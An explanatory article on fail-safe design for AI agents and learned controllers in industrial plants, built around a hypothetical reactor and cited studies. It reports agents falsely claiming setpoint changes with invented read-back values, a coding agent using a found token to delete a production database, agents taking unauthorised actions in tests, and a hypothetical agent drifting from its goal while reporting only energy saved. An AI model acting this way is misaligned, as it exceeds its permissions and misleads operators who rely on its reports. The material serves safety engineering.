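# Designing safe failure behaviour for AI components in industrial control systems

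## Industrial control layers and what it means to fail safely

An industrial control system is the set of sensors, computers, valves and motors that keeps a physical process, such as a chemical reaction or a water supply, within intended conditions. The computers in these systems have followed fixed rules for decades, but plants are now beginning to add AI components. One kind is the learned controller, which is trained on data or in simulation, for example by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a score). Another is the AI agent, which uses a large language model (LLM) to choose and carry out steps towards a goal by calling software tools. Either can issue a wrong command without crashing or raising an error, so the designer has to decide in advance what the plant does when that happens.

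In a hypothetical reactor, a reaction that gives off heat runs at 80 °C, and water flowing through a jacket around the vessel removes the heat. An alarm sounds at 90 °C, an automatic trip (an emergency shutdown) activates at 100 °C, and the vessel is damaged at 115 °C. Without cooling, the temperature rises 2 °C a minute. An AI agent reviews the target temperature every 30 minutes and may change it.

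### From sensor to valve

A sensor in the vessel sends its measurement to a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that repeatedly reads sensors, runs fixed logic and sets outputs. The PLC compares the measurement with the setpoint, or target value, and moves the valve that lets water into the jacket. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, describes control loops in general the same way: a sensor measures, a controller computes a correction from the measurement and the setpoint, and an actuator such as a valve, breaker or motor applies it.

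The PLC works in a scan cycle. According to *ESBMC-GraphPLC* (2026), a paper on proving PLC programs correct, the PLC copies all its inputs into memory, runs the program from start to finish, writes the results to the actuators, handles network messages and starts again, typically every 1 to 100 milliseconds. This order is a convention. *ESBMC-PLC* (2026), a related paper, reports that IEC 61131-3, the international standard for PLC languages, does not define how a scan reads inputs and writes outputs, so a designer who needs to know exactly when a new setpoint takes effect has to check the particular controller.

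Inside the program, the usual rule for moving the valve is proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control. With *e* as the measured temperature minus the setpoint:

valve opening = K₁ · e + K₂ · ∫ e dt + K₃ · de/dt

The first term responds to the present error, the second to the accumulated error and the third to how fast the error is changing. Engineers tune the three constants to the vessel. At 82 °C against a setpoint of 80 °C, *e* is 2 °C and the valve opens further. The formula does not test whether the setpoint is sensible. If the setpoint is changed to 95 °C, the controller will reduce the cooling until the reactor reaches 95 °C, then hold it there just as accurately.

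Supervisory software sits above the PLCs. It collects their readings, shows them to operators on screens and sends commands back down; IBM's *What is operational technology (OT)?* lists start, stop, change setpoint and switch mode. In one layout that NIST describes, a control centre polls its field controllers at fixed intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds, and sends new setpoints as needed. Control loops can also be nested, so the reactor's temperature controller might set a target water flow for a second controller to maintain. PLCs were therefore taking setpoints from other machines long before anyone considered connecting a language model. The reactor's agent works much more slowly than the PLC, which completes 18,000 scans, at 100 milliseconds each, between one of the agent's reviews and the next.

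### Interlocks and the safety instrumented system

An interlock is a fixed rule that blocks or forces an action regardless of the setpoint. For example, the reactor's feed valve cannot open unless the stirrer is turning. Interlocks often run in the same PLC as the ordinary control logic, in which case a PLC failure disables both.

A safety instrumented system has its own sensors, logic and valves or switches, and it brings the plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset limit. The reactor's safety instrumented system trips at 100 °C, closing the reactant feed and opening an emergency cooling line that the ordinary controller cannot operate.

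The process industries' standard for these systems is IEC 61511. In its guidance volume, IEC (2003), the International Electrotechnical Commission, sets out why designers normally keep the safety system apart from the ordinary control system. If the two share one valve and the valve sticks, the plant loses control and shutdown at the same moment. IEC also names failure of ordinary control as an important cause of "demands", the occasions on which the safety system has to act. An AI component that writes setpoints falls on the ordinary side of that division, and its errors are one more source of demands. (IEC replaced the 2003 edition of the standard's first part with a 2016 one, so anyone designing to a clause should check the current wording.)

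Separating safety functions from control functions does not guarantee safety. *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time* (Akintoye and Harrow, 2016) describes how both failed at the Buncefield oil depot in Britain. A level sensor on a tank failed, so no alarm reached the operator. The independent switch that should have shut off the incoming flow also failed, the tank overflowed, and an explosion followed. Some newer safety systems are also less separate than the classic design. NIST describes products that combine control and safety functions, sometimes in a single device. On a plant that uses such a product, somebody has to establish that the AI component cannot write to the safety logic.

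### Three places for an AI component

An AI component can enter this structure at three points, and they differ in what stands between a wrong output and the valve.

The AI component can recommend a value, such as 78 °C, that reaches the PLC only if an operator enters it. This protection depends on the operator's attention, which may fade after a few hundred sound recommendations.

An AI component can write setpoints to a conventional controller, as the reactor's agent does, without a person having to review them. The PID loop still runs underneath, so the valve keeps responding to the actual temperature many times a second even if the agent is slow or stops sending setpoints.

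An AI component can also drive the actuator directly, as a learned controller that replaces the PID formula and computes the valve position in every cycle of the control loop. A wrong output affects the water flow within one cycle, and a late output leaves the valve in its last position.

In their joint guidance on AI in industrial plants, CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cyber security agencies, distinguish more coarsely between passive systems, whose recommendations can go through a plant's existing change procedures, and active ones that influence control, where problems can escalate before operators notice. They place predictive machine-learning models close to the process, where some PLCs already run small pre-trained models to detect anomalies, and LLMs mostly in the business network. An LLM agent with write access to a reactor setpoint falls outside that pattern, and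 the agencies advise against leaving safety decisions to LLMs. Their list of AI uses includes both established and potential ones, so it is weak evidence of what plants actually run.

Software already writes setpoints without AI. Scripted automation, for example, is conventional software that follows fixed rules to read and write plant values through programming interfaces (APIs). For the reactor, an engineer might write a script that lowers the setpoint by 2 °C whenever the cooling water arrives warmer than 25 °C. The PLC handles the script's setpoint as it would handle one from an operator or an agent. But an engineer can read the script and work out every value it could write, whereas an agent can produce an invented setpoint, one with no support in plant data, limits or instructions.

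### Safe states, and three ways to fail

A safe state is a plant condition in which the hazard in question cannot develop. Under IEC guidance, designers should specify it physically, by stating which flows start or stop, which valves open or close, and whether pumps and stirrers run. In the safe state for the reactor's overheating hazard, the feed valve is closed, the emergency cooling valve is open, and the stirrer is running.

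"Off" is often the safe state, but sometimes it is the worst choice. Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time* gives the example of a large spinning motor, which a safety system would normally stop but must keep running if it is holding an aeroplane in the air. IEC (2003) says in the first part of its standard that some safe states in process plants also exist only while control of the process continues, for a short time or indefinitely. For example, if a reactor's contents keep reacting after the feed closes, the emergency cooling has to keep working.

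A **fail-safe** design goes to the safe state when a component fails. For example, a cooling valve can have a spring that pushes it open whenever the control signal or the air supply is lost. A watchdog does something similar for software, using an external timer that the control program has to reset at regular intervals. If the program hangs, the resets stop and the watchdog cuts power to the outputs, which are designed to be safe when unpowered. The drawback of fail-safe design is lost production, and IEC records "nuisance failure" and "spurious trip" as other names for a safe failure. A watchdog also detects only a program that has stopped, so an agent that was running normally but writing the wrong number would still reset the timer.

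A **fail-operational** design keeps the process running on a backup. For example, a second cooling pump starts when the first one stops, keeping the reactor at 80 °C. This protects only against failures in the parts that are duplicated, and IEC observes that control systems in the process industries sometimes have redundant processors but usually have only one of each sensor and valve. Identical backups can also fail together. IEC gives the example of a safety system that reduces risk by a factor of about 3,300, and warns against assuming that two of them reduce it by a factor of ten million, because shared technology, a shared specification and shared human mistakes can make both fail at once. A standby copy of the same AI model, reading the same data, is an extreme case of this.

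**Graceful degradation** means continuing to operate at reduced performance. For example, if the reactor's agent becomes unavailable, the PLC returns to a fixed setpoint of 80 °C, an operator cuts the feed rate by a fifth to leave more margin, and the plant makes less product until the agent is back. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend this kind of arrangement when they ask for mechanisms that revert to traditional automation or manual control. Any predefined response that takes over is called a fallback.

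All of this concerns what happens after a failure, which is separate from making failures rarer. The IEC distinguishes fault avoidance, which keeps faults out of a system, from fault tolerance, which lets a system continue to perform a required function when faults are present. Improving the model is fault avoidance. The reactor's agent makes 48 reviews a day, or about 17,500 a year. If one review in 10,000 produced a dangerous setpoint, the plant would see one or two a year. A model with a tenth of that error rate would produce one roughly every six years, but each would do as much harm as before.

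IEC limits how far designers can rely on low failure rates, even for conventional equipment. Unless a control system meets the full safety standard, a designer may not claim that it fails dangerously, for a given hazard, less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. To reach that rate, the agent could make at most one dangerous error in 200,000 reviews. IEC also distinguishes random hardware failures, whose rates engineers can predict, from systematic failures, which result from mistakes in specification, design or software and have no reliable failure rate. A model's wrong answers seem much more like systematic failures, which is a strong reason to design the fallback first and not depend on improvements in the model.

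### How long the reactor allows

How fast a fallback has to be depends on the process safety time, the time from the initiating failure to the harmful event if no protection acts. For the reactor, with loss of cooling as the initiating failure:

(115 °C − 80 °C) ÷ 2 °C per minute = 17.5 minutes

| Minutes after cooling stops | Temperature | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 °C | Cooling fails |
| 5 | 90 °C | Alarm |
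| 10 | 100 °C | Automatic trip |
| 17.5 | 115 °C | Vessel damage |

Engineers disagree about when to start counting. Akintoye and Harrow quote the definition that starts at the initial failure, but their own formula counts from the alarm, which would give the reactor 12.5 minutes. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, counts from the trip point because it may be impossible to determine when the initiating failure occurred. That would give 7.5 minutes. An article in the refining magazine PTQ (*Revamps 2025 Issue*, 2025) counts from the initial failure but divides the time at the trip point: 10 minutes to reach it, then 7.5 minutes in which the safety system must finish its work. This is the clearest of the four approaches, and anyone comparing two safety documents should check which starting point each one uses.

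The constant rate of 2 °C a minute is a simplification. Reactions that give off heat generally speed up as they get hotter, so a real vessel would probably cover the last 15 degrees faster than the first. Akintoye and Harrow check their hand calculations against a dynamic simulation of the plant for reasons like this.

In the 7.5 minutes after the trip, the sensor must register the limit, the logic must act and the valves must finish moving. A common rule of thumb allows the safety system half the available time, here 3 minutes 45 seconds. Dearden considers the rule somewhat arbitrary and shows that it amounts to assuming the equipment slows by about 7% a year, compounded over ten years. That rate is too pessimistic for a clean electrical switch but may be about right for a valve in a fouling liquid.

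An operator cannot respond fast enough to replace the safety system. Akintoye and Harrow cite industry guidance that a person needs at least 20 to 30 minutes to notice a safety alarm, understand the problem, decide what to do and act, but only 12.5 minutes separate the alarm from damage to the reactor. Operators also had far too little time in the three scenarios they simulated for a xylene plant, and they concluded that an alarm could not count as a layer of protection there.

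The agent is in an even worse position and cannot protect the reactor, because it acts only every 30 minutes. If the cooling fails just after a review, the vessel is damaged 12.5 minutes before the next one. If failures occur at random times, a review falls between the failure and the trip in only one case in three. A faster agent would not solve this, because it can change only the setpoint. With the temperature above target, the PID controller is already opening the water valve as far as it will go, and lowering the setpoint has no effect when there is no water in the pipe.

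However, the agent can also cause the problem. Suppose it writes a setpoint of 110 °C. The controller throttles the cooling, the temperature climbs by at most 2 °C a minute, and the trip acts at 100 °C regardless of the setpoint. If the agent had written 95 °C instead, the alarm would have sounded at 90 °C, but the trip would never have acted unless the temperature overshot the setpoint. The reactor would have run 15 °C too hot until somebody noticed and corrected the setpoint.

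## How AI agents fail differently from PLCs and scripted automation

A PLC, a script and an AI agent can each give a reactor a wrong setpoint. They differ in how easily an engineer can reproduce the error, notice it, foresee it and remove it.

| | PLC | Scripted automation | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical failures | Broken output card, lost power, error in the logic | Timeout, stale data, format error, duplicate write | Plausible wrong value, false report of an action, and all the script failures |
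| Same conditions, same result? | Yes, apart from hardware faults | Yes, if the network also behaves the same way | Often not |
| Does the failure announce itself? | Hardware faults usually do, logic errors do not | Timeouts and format errors do, stale data and duplicates only if someone wrote a check | Usually not |
| Can engineers list the failure modes beforehand? | Largely | Largely, by going through each call in the code | Only as broad types |
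| What does repair mean? | Replace the part or correct the logic, then retest | Correct the code and add a test | Change the prompt, the data or the model, then measure whether the error has become rarer |

### Faults in PLCs and scripts

PLC hardware can break, for example when an output card dies and the cooling valve stops receiving a signal. PLCs run self-tests, so a dead card usually raises an alarm. The program can also be wrong. Suppose a reactor's stirrer interlock checks only whether the stirrer's motor is drawing current. If the shaft snaps, the motor still draws some current, and the PLC lets the feed valve open although nothing is stirring the vessel. No alarm sounds, because the PLC is executing its program correctly. But the mistake recurs every time the shaft snaps, so an engineer can reproduce it on a test bench, find the faulty line and correct it.

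An engineer can test every case of a small program. If its outputs depend only on 20 on/off inputs, there are 1,048,576 input combinations, and a test rig can test them all in about 29 hours at 100 milliseconds a scan. Timers and stored values multiply the cases, which makes mathematical proof tools for PLC code useful. Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025) write in *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* that engineers can assure a deterministic agent by examining every pair of state and action, but that this does not work for agents built on generative AI.

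Scripts can fail in more ways than PLCs because they depend on networks and other people's software. For example, a script might lower a reactor's setpoint by 2 °C when the incoming cooling water is warmer than 25 °C. If the plant's server does not respond in time, the script stops with a timeout error. If a software update makes the server return "25,4" with a comma, the script cannot read the number and stops with a format error. If the server returns a reading from 40 minutes ago, the script acts on stale data and raises no error. If the connection drops after the script sends the command but before it receives confirmation, the script may send the command again, lowering the setpoint from 80 °C to 76 °C instead of 78 °C.

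Conventional automation can also fail silently, but an engineer can check what each call in the script does if the reply is late, old, malformed or repeated. Well-known remedies include comparing a reading's timestamp with the clock and sending commands such as "set to 78 °C", which do no harm if they arrive twice.

An agent can fail in all of these ways too, because it reads and writes plant values through the same kinds of interface. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025), which describes an agent framework for industrial automation, therefore lists timeouts, retries and concurrency controls among its safeguards. These safeguards do not catch an answer that arrives on time and in the right format but contains a wrong number.

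### What changes with an agent

A language model calculates probabilities for what comes next in a text, and the software around it usually picks among the likely continuations at random. The same question can therefore produce 80 °C one time and 82 °C the next. Engineers can remove most of this randomness by setting a sampling parameter called temperature to zero, which makes the answers more repeatable but no more correct. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) tested LLM agents on a simulated reactor and distillation plant with 20 fault scenarios, and ran three of its four models at temperature zero. The smallest, Llama 3.2 3B, issued no command in four scenarios where a pump had failed and a standby pump was available, unless the researchers added a structured checking procedure.

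The prompt is also rarely the same twice, because it includes the latest readings, the time and the agent's earlier notes. Bellay and colleagues point out that safety engineers rely on small changes in input producing small changes in output, and that large generative models do not reliably behave this way. A script's output can also change abruptly. The cooling-water script moves the setpoint at 25.1 °C and not at 24.9 °C, but an engineer set that threshold and knows where it is.

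An agent's failures are also hard to notice. In a trial at the Swedish research institute RISE, reported in etn.se's *Ingen AI-agent upptäckte den felaktiga sensorn*, AI agents supervised the drying kiln of a simulated sawmill and could request actions within fixed limits. A moisture sensor gradually began to give false readings. None of the models identified the fault, no alarm sounded, and the simulated timber was damaged. This is a reason not to rely on an agent to detect slow faults until someone has tested it on them. The trial does not show that agents are worse than PLCs here, because a conventional controller would also have acted on the false readings.

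Bellay and colleagues list several agent failures, including fabricating missing data, losing track of earlier instructions, misjudging confidence and reporting actions wrongly. The list is useful in a hazard review, but its entries are much broader than those for a script. A script failure such as "the server returns an old reading" is one event with one remedy, whereas "the agent fabricates missing data" covers every value the agent could write.

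Agents are also harder to repair than scripts. Vyas and Mercangöz took six scenarios in which an agent had failed and added information to the prompt, including an operating manual and descriptions of how the process behaves. The additions did not consistently help. In several trials, the models still proposed pumping more liquid out of a drum that was already draining, although the prompt contained the relevant information. An engineer who corrects a script can expect the fault to be gone, but the only way to check a corrected agent is to run the scenarios again, and an agent that passes ten runs may still fail a later one.

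### Random and systematic failure

Functional safety, the discipline behind standards such as IEC 61511, treats random hardware failures and systematic failures differently. A random failure comes from physical wear, such as corrosion in a relay, and across many identical relays its rate is steady enough to measure. With a failure rate λ, the chance that a relay fails within a time *t* is:

P = 1 − e^(−λt)

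A relay that fails on average once per million hours has about a 0.9% chance of failing in a year. If either of two independent relays can do the job, the chance that both fail in the same year is about 0.008%.

A systematic failure follows from a mistake built into the system, as in the stirrer interlock. It recurs whenever the same conditions arise, until somebody corrects the mistake. A second PLC running the same program would open the feed valve at the same moment. Since such mistakes have no reliable failure rate, the standards mainly control how people specify, write and check the software.

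By this definition, an agent's wrong setpoint is systematic. The model's parameters do not wear out, and the same parameters, prompt and random draws produce essentially the same result. A wrong result comes from the training, the prompt or missing information.

An AI agent's errors look random to control room operators. They come at irregular intervals, and the agent may answer the same question correctly a minute later. This is partly because the model samples at random from possible continuations, and partly because the conditions that trigger errors are scattered across far more situations than anyone can map. If a prompt contains 40 readings with 100 distinguishable values each, there are 100⁴⁰ (10⁸⁰) possible sets of readings, before counting any text.

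Designers can be misled if they treat an AI agent's measured error rate like a relay's, because the agent's errors can cluster in unusual conditions. Relays of the same type in the same conditions do not bunch their failures this way. Suppose the reactor's agent errs once in 10,000 reviews on ordinary feed but in half of its reviews on an unusual feed, because the limit for that feed is in a document the agent rarely opens. If the unusual feed runs for two days a year, the agent makes about 48 errors in those 96 reviews and about two in the other 17,424. The average of one error in roughly 350 reviews is far too low for the unusual feed and far too high for ordinary feed.

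Duplicating the model brings little benefit, for the same reason. Vyas and Mercangöz had a second call to the same model review each proposal before it went to the simulated plant. With GPT-5 nano, plant stops rose from 9 to 11 of the 20 scenarios when the agent could act repeatedly, and fell from 7 to 6 when it acted only on certain events. Stops rose from 13 to 15 with Llama 3.2 3B and stayed at 7 with the other two models. The researchers ran each scenario only once, so differences of one or two stops mean little, but none of these results is close to the hundredfold gain from a second relay.

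*AI Hallucination Cases* (Chambers, 2025), a post to a system-safety mailing list, reproduces a message from Peter Ladkin about IEC 61508, the general standard to which IEC 61511 refers. Ladkin reported that none of the people he knew who were working on the third edition saw any way for a deep neural network to meet the software requirements in Part 3. Many of them were drafting a separate document, ISO/IEC 22440, on how to use such networks in an encapsulated form inside critical systems. This is one person's account of his colleagues' opinions in July 2025, but it fits the definitions, because the standard requires evidence about how people specified and wrote the code, and nobody wrote the rules inside a trained network.

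### How a language model invents a setpoint

Suppose the feed now in the reactor contains an impurity that decomposes and gives off gas above 82 °C. The plant's batch sheet lists that temperature as the safe limit. At the next review, the agent is supposed to look up the sheet and propose a setpoint.

The process begins with a prompt. The software assembles the instructions, the latest readings and whatever documents the agent has retrieved into one long text. The model divides this text into tokens, which are short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. For every token in its vocabulary, it then calculates the probability that this token comes next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the steps:

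P(answer) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

If the batch sheet is in the prompt, its 82 °C limit usually makes the model unlikely to output a higher value. The sheet may be missing because the search returned the wrong batch or because the agent never ran the search. A database returns an error or an empty field when a record is missing, but a language model still produces a next token, because its probabilities always add up to one. It might write "I cannot find the limit", or it might write a number that often appears near words like "reactor" and "setpoint", or near the 80 °C already in the prompt. If 84 has a probability of 5%, it will come up an average of 2.4 times in a day of 48 such reviews.

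The software then reads the answer and fills in a command to change the setpoint to 84 °C. The command has no field for the number's source, so an invented 84 is identical to one copied from a batch sheet. If the agent also gives a reason, such as "84 °C is within the limit for this feed", the same process generated that sentence, so it is not evidence that the agent looked anything up.

*Large Language Models Hallucination*, a survey by Alansari and Luqman (2025), defines hallucination as content that is fluent and syntactically correct but either factually wrong or unsupported by external evidence. Under this definition, an agent that writes a setpoint of 80 °C every half hour without consulting anything is hallucinating each time, even though on most days every setpoint will be right. A record of correct setpoints therefore does not show that the agent has been reading the batch sheets.

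Supplying the right record does not remove the problem either. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) notes that in 2017, before today's large models, neural systems that turned data records into sentences already produced fluent text that misstated those records. The reactor's agent could have the correct batch sheet in its prompt and still take the figure from the line for last week's feed.

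*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that some errors arise statistically in early training, wherever a model cannot distinguish incorrect statements from facts, and that they persist because later training and grading reward guesses. On a test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. At the reactor, leaving the setpoint at 80 °C does almost no harm, while a wrong guess could mean losing the batch or the vessel. Kalai and colleagues want the developers of the dominant benchmarks to stop penalising admissions of uncertainty, but a plant designer has no control over that and has to assume that the model will sometimes guess.

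### Two wrong setpoints: 176 and 84

An agent might take the normal temperature, 176 °F, from an American supplier's data sheet and write 176 into a field that the PLC reads as degrees Celsius. The temperature is correct, but the agent failed to convert it to 80 °C.

This error is large and easy to stop. If an engineer has programmed the PLC to accept setpoints only from 70 to 88 °C, it rejects the command. Without that limit, the trip stops the reactor at 100 °C, as it would for a setpoint of 110 °C, and the plant loses production but not the vessel. A script can make the same mistake, but it would do so on every run, so somebody would probably find it on the first day of testing.

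Suppose the agent writes a setpoint of 84 °C for the feed that is safe only to 82 °C. The value is within the permitted range and only 4 °C from normal. The PLC accepts it, and the temperature can pass 82 °C after one minute. The controller then holds the reactor at 84 °C, well below the alarm and the trip. The next review is up to 29 minutes away, and it may not help because the prompt will show a setpoint and a temperature that are both 84 °C, which looks like a plant under good control.

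The error of 96 degrees is less dangerous than the error of four because most protective limits on a plant are set to catch extreme values. A model trained to produce likely text tends to produce ordinary values, which those limits can miss. Catching the 84 requires checking it against the limit for the feed in the vessel.

The closest experimental parallel comes from Vyas and Mercangöz's simulated plant. In one scenario, a drum at the top of the distillation column was leaking. An agent whose commands were checked only for format and permitted range lowered the drum's liquid level setpoint. The command passed both checks, but it made the control system withdraw more liquid from a vessel that was already losing it. The plant tripped after about 23 minutes, compared with about 46 minutes with no agent. In another scenario, an agent's repeated small changes to feed rate and pressure emptied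 the same drum and stopped the plant after the original fault had gone. These are single simulated runs, and the researchers paused the simulated clock while the model was working, so the timings favour the agent compared with a real plant.

*An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (2025) describes a precaution against a similar problem in machines that process material on rolls. The framework's safety filter includes a measure specifically for changes that satisfy every constraint but worsen control quality. According to the paper, human operators would recognise such a change as bad, but with a language model somebody has to test for it explicitly.

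### Fourteen runs on a working plant

Most tests of LLM agents in process control use simulators. In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) let agents change setpoints on a real plant that supplies a test chamber with very dry air, as an industrial dry room would need. The plant, at the Korea Institute of Energy Research, consists of commercial equipment, including a moisture-absorbing rotor, a chiller and electric heaters, all controlled by a PLC. Several research groups use it daily.

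In eight of the 14 runs, the agent's task was to make the air leaving the chamber slightly more humid by raising its dew point to between −24 and −21 °C. In the other six, the task was to warm the chamber by 0.6 °C. The agent could change only one setpoint in each run. Every ten minutes, the software prompted the agent to continue, and every command went through a safety layer that the agent could not alter. Most runs used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with about 750 billion parameters. Some of the dew-point runs used gpt-5.6-sol, a closed frontier model.

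The agents reached the target in 12 of the 14 runs. All eight dew-point runs succeeded within 15 to 21 minutes of the first accepted command, and four of the six temperature runs succeeded within 57 to 65 minutes. In the other two, other users' experiments had left the chamber unusually warm at the start, so it is unclear whether the agents could have reached the target.

The safety layer's log looks less comfortable. Of the 61 commands that reached it, it refused 25, or 41%:

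- 15 named a setpoint that the run did not permit: the chilled-water setpoint 11 times, the drying rotor's three times and the fan's once.
- 9 would have exceeded the limit on cumulative change.
- 1 was too large a step.

This error rate is for agents that were not fully briefed. Joo and Kim told them the goal but not which setpoint they were permitted to change or its limits, so the agents had to discover both from the refusals. Many of the wrong choices also made engineering sense, since the plant's own documentation advises adjusting the chilled water together with the supply air. Even so, a script written for this task would contain the address of one setpoint and could not have sent a command to the fan. The agents tried whatever seemed related to the goal from what they knew of the plant, and one kept requesting changes after reaching the cumulative limit, until five refusals in a row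 ended the run.

The agents' reports were worse than their actions. Joo and Kim compared each factual claim in the agents' responses with the evidence available at that turn. For GLM-5.2, between 24% and 68% of the claims in a run were unsupported. For gpt-5.6-sol, which took readings from the plant at every turn, the share was 4% to 19%. When the software included current readings in each of GLM-5.2's prompts and re-prompted the model if it had not called a tool, the share was 31% to 38%, against 47% to 59% in comparable runs without this help. Two language models scored the claims, and one of them, gpt-5.6-sol, was judging its own runs. The other judge's figures for each run were close to gpt-5.6-sol's, which makes favouritism a less likely explanation for its lower share.

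In at least four of the 14 runs, the agent reported setpoint changes that had never happened. In one of them, a temperature run, it issued no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes but reported five setpoint changes during that time. Four of those reports included a confirming value supposedly read back from the plant. Twice the agent saw that the setpoint had not moved and attributed the difference to the plant. An operator who relied on these reports might have sent a technician to look for a fault in a working PLC.

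Bellay and colleagues had already described this type of failure, giving the example of an agent that carries out two steps of a five-step task and reports all five. A carelessly written script can also log a failed write as successful, but it does so in the same way every time and does not make up a read-back value. Joo and Kim conclude that the safety layer's log should be the record of what happened, regardless of what the agent reports.

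The same study also offers evidence on how to correct agents' misjudgements. In a separate test on recorded plant data, four models worked through nine tasks, each with a plausible misjudgement built in. The models avoided the main misjudgement in 60.5% of trials when given only the names and units of the measurements, and in 80.2% when the prompt included a detailed text about the plant. The gain came almost entirely where the text stated what the task required. Where that information was missing, the models sometimes supplied it themselves. In one trial without the text, GLM-5.2 invented a meaning for a status code. Lessons left in a searchable operating journal helped little, because the models called the search tool in only 4 of 80 diagnosis trials. If an engineer writes "84 °C is too hot for this feed" in the journal, the agent may never read it.

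These results come from one plant, with a few runs in each setting, and the live runs were exploratory. The tasks also left room for error because the chamber takes hours to respond fully and its target was less than a degree away. The study shows that these failures occur with recent models on real equipment, but the percentages would not apply to a reactor.

### Does only the action need to be deterministic?

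Beneke, marketing lead at XMPro, which sells agent systems, argues in *The Myth of Non-Determinism* that industrial plants were never fully predictable. Valves stick, sensors are noisy, and two competent operators handle the same breakdown differently. In Beneke's view, plants are safe because this variation stays within fixed boundaries, so an agent's reasoning can also vary freely, provided that a deterministic layer checks each action before execution and the result is traceable. The article contains no test results, but the argument still deserves an answer, and researchers make a version of it too. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) treats the model as a planner whose every proposal must pass an external rule-based or simulation-based validator before it reaches the plant.

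A PID temperature controller opens its valve slightly differently each time because conditions in the plant vary. It follows a formula that an engineer can read, so anyone who knows the temperature history can calculate what the controller will do. An AI agent adds variation of its own, and engineers have no such formula for calculating what it will do.

The setpoint of 84 °C is a test of this conclusion. Beneke describes three boundaries. The first is the range of actions the agent may propose, and 84 °C lies within the permitted 70 to 88 °C. The second is the control system's own interlocks, which are satisfied because the stirrer is turning. The third is the safety instrumented system, which acts at 100 °C. All three are deterministic, and they will allow 84 °C every time the agent proposes it. The log will record exactly when the value went through, which helps an investigation but does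 not protect the reactor.

An engineer can add a rule that the setpoint may not exceed the limit for the current feed. If the checking software identifies the feed from a source other than the agent, the rule blocks a setpoint of 84 °C just as reliably. So the reply holds for hazards that somebody has foreseen and written a rule for, because determinism guarantees that the check applies its rules the same way each time, but not that the rules cover every case.

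*Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes an agent directing a real machine that coats mirrors with thin layers. The agent's commands are subject to the same interlocks as the operator's panel, which is sound design. But the paper acknowledges that this safety layer constrains the machine and has no model of the coating process, so somebody has to judge the finished coating separately. Inspecting the result afterwards is workable for a mirror, which can be thrown away if it is spoiled, but not for a reactor running above the limit for its feed.

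If a feed is seriously dangerous above 82 °C, the trip should be set for it, whether an agent or a human operator chooses the setpoint. In that situation, the 84 °C case is a mistake in the hazard analysis. But a trip at 82 °C would also shut the reactor down during harmless fluctuations on ordinary feed, and changing the trip setting for each batch creates opportunities for error in the one system that has to be right. Plants therefore keep many narrower limits in procedures and batch sheets, and rely on people to read them. An agent that replaces those people has to read the limits itself.

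Agents are attractive because they can respond to situations nobody wrote rules for, but rule-based checks are most likely to have gaps in those same situations. If engineers could write a rule for every situation, a script could probably choose the setpoint as well. Checks can still help, because it is often easier to state which setpoints are unacceptable than to find the best one. In simulations by Vyas and Mercangöz, 18 of the 20 scenarios ended in a plant stop without an agent. That fell to 9 when GPT-5 nano acted repeatedly with only format and range checks, and to 5 with deterministic checks on evidence, authority and procedure. On balance the agent helped, and the checks seem to have helped further. But Vyas and Mercangöz say that an action can pass those procedural checks and still have a bad effect on the process.

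A value that was right when the agent began its review can also be wrong by the time the command arrives. *From Detection to Action* (2026), on using LLM agents to handle plant faults, warns that a plausible action can be unsafe because it is late or because it is incorrect. A check that compares 84 °C with the limit for the previous feed would accept the value and log the decision as correct.

### The record of real incidents

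As of autumn 2026, there appears to be no publicly documented case of an AI agent's command causing an accident at an industrial plant. The closest cases come from laboratories and ordinary computing.

The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* (2026) reports that a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the production database and backups of PocketOS, which supplies software to rental businesses. According to the company's founder, the agent ran into a credential problem during a routine task, found an access token elsewhere in the system and used it to issue the deletion. The token had no restrictions on its use, and the deletion required no confirmation. The command was valid and raised no error, much like a setpoint of 84 °C. The agent later wrote that it had "guessed instead of verifying". That may be true, but the explanation is generated text like the agent's other answers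 and does not establish the cause.

InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) describes security tests by the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton in which AI models broke into an isolated laboratory network and moved a robot arm. The models were carrying out the attack they had been given, and a person approved each physical action, so the tests are better evidence of what an attacker could do than of how a plant's own agent fails.

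The absence of plant accidents is only weak evidence that AI agents are safe. Few plants have probably given an agent write access so far, and those that have may not publish their near misses. *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* (2026), an opinion article in Eurasia Review, notes that there is no common international record of AI agents' failures and near misses. If a plant's command checker refused an agent's setpoint, the event would probably be recorded only in that plant's own log. The article also cites tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which agents took unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 runs. The tests deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, and the investigators found no resulting harm.

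## Goal drift during long operation

An agent can work correctly for days and then get worse. Suppose engineers tell the reactor's agent to use as little cooling energy as possible while keeping a by-product below 1% of the product. A hotter reactor needs less chilled water, so a higher setpoint saves energy. Above 83 °C, however, the by-product exceeds 1%. For the first week, the agent reads each laboratory result before changing anything and holds the reactor at 82 °C. In the third week, it stops opening the results and raises the setpoint by half a degree at each review. Six hours later, the setpoint is 88 °C, the highest value the PLC accepts, and the agent reports only the energy saved.

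Goal drift is a gradual departure from the goal people gave the agent. The term describes behaviour and implies nothing about what the model "wants", so an engineer can identify drift from the plant's records. None of the 12 steps looks wrong by itself, and neither the 90 °C alarm nor the 100 °C trip activates.

### Telling drift from other faults

Three other faults can also leave the reactor too hot, but they need different repairs.

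| Fault | Reactor example | Effect of restarting the agent with its original instructions |
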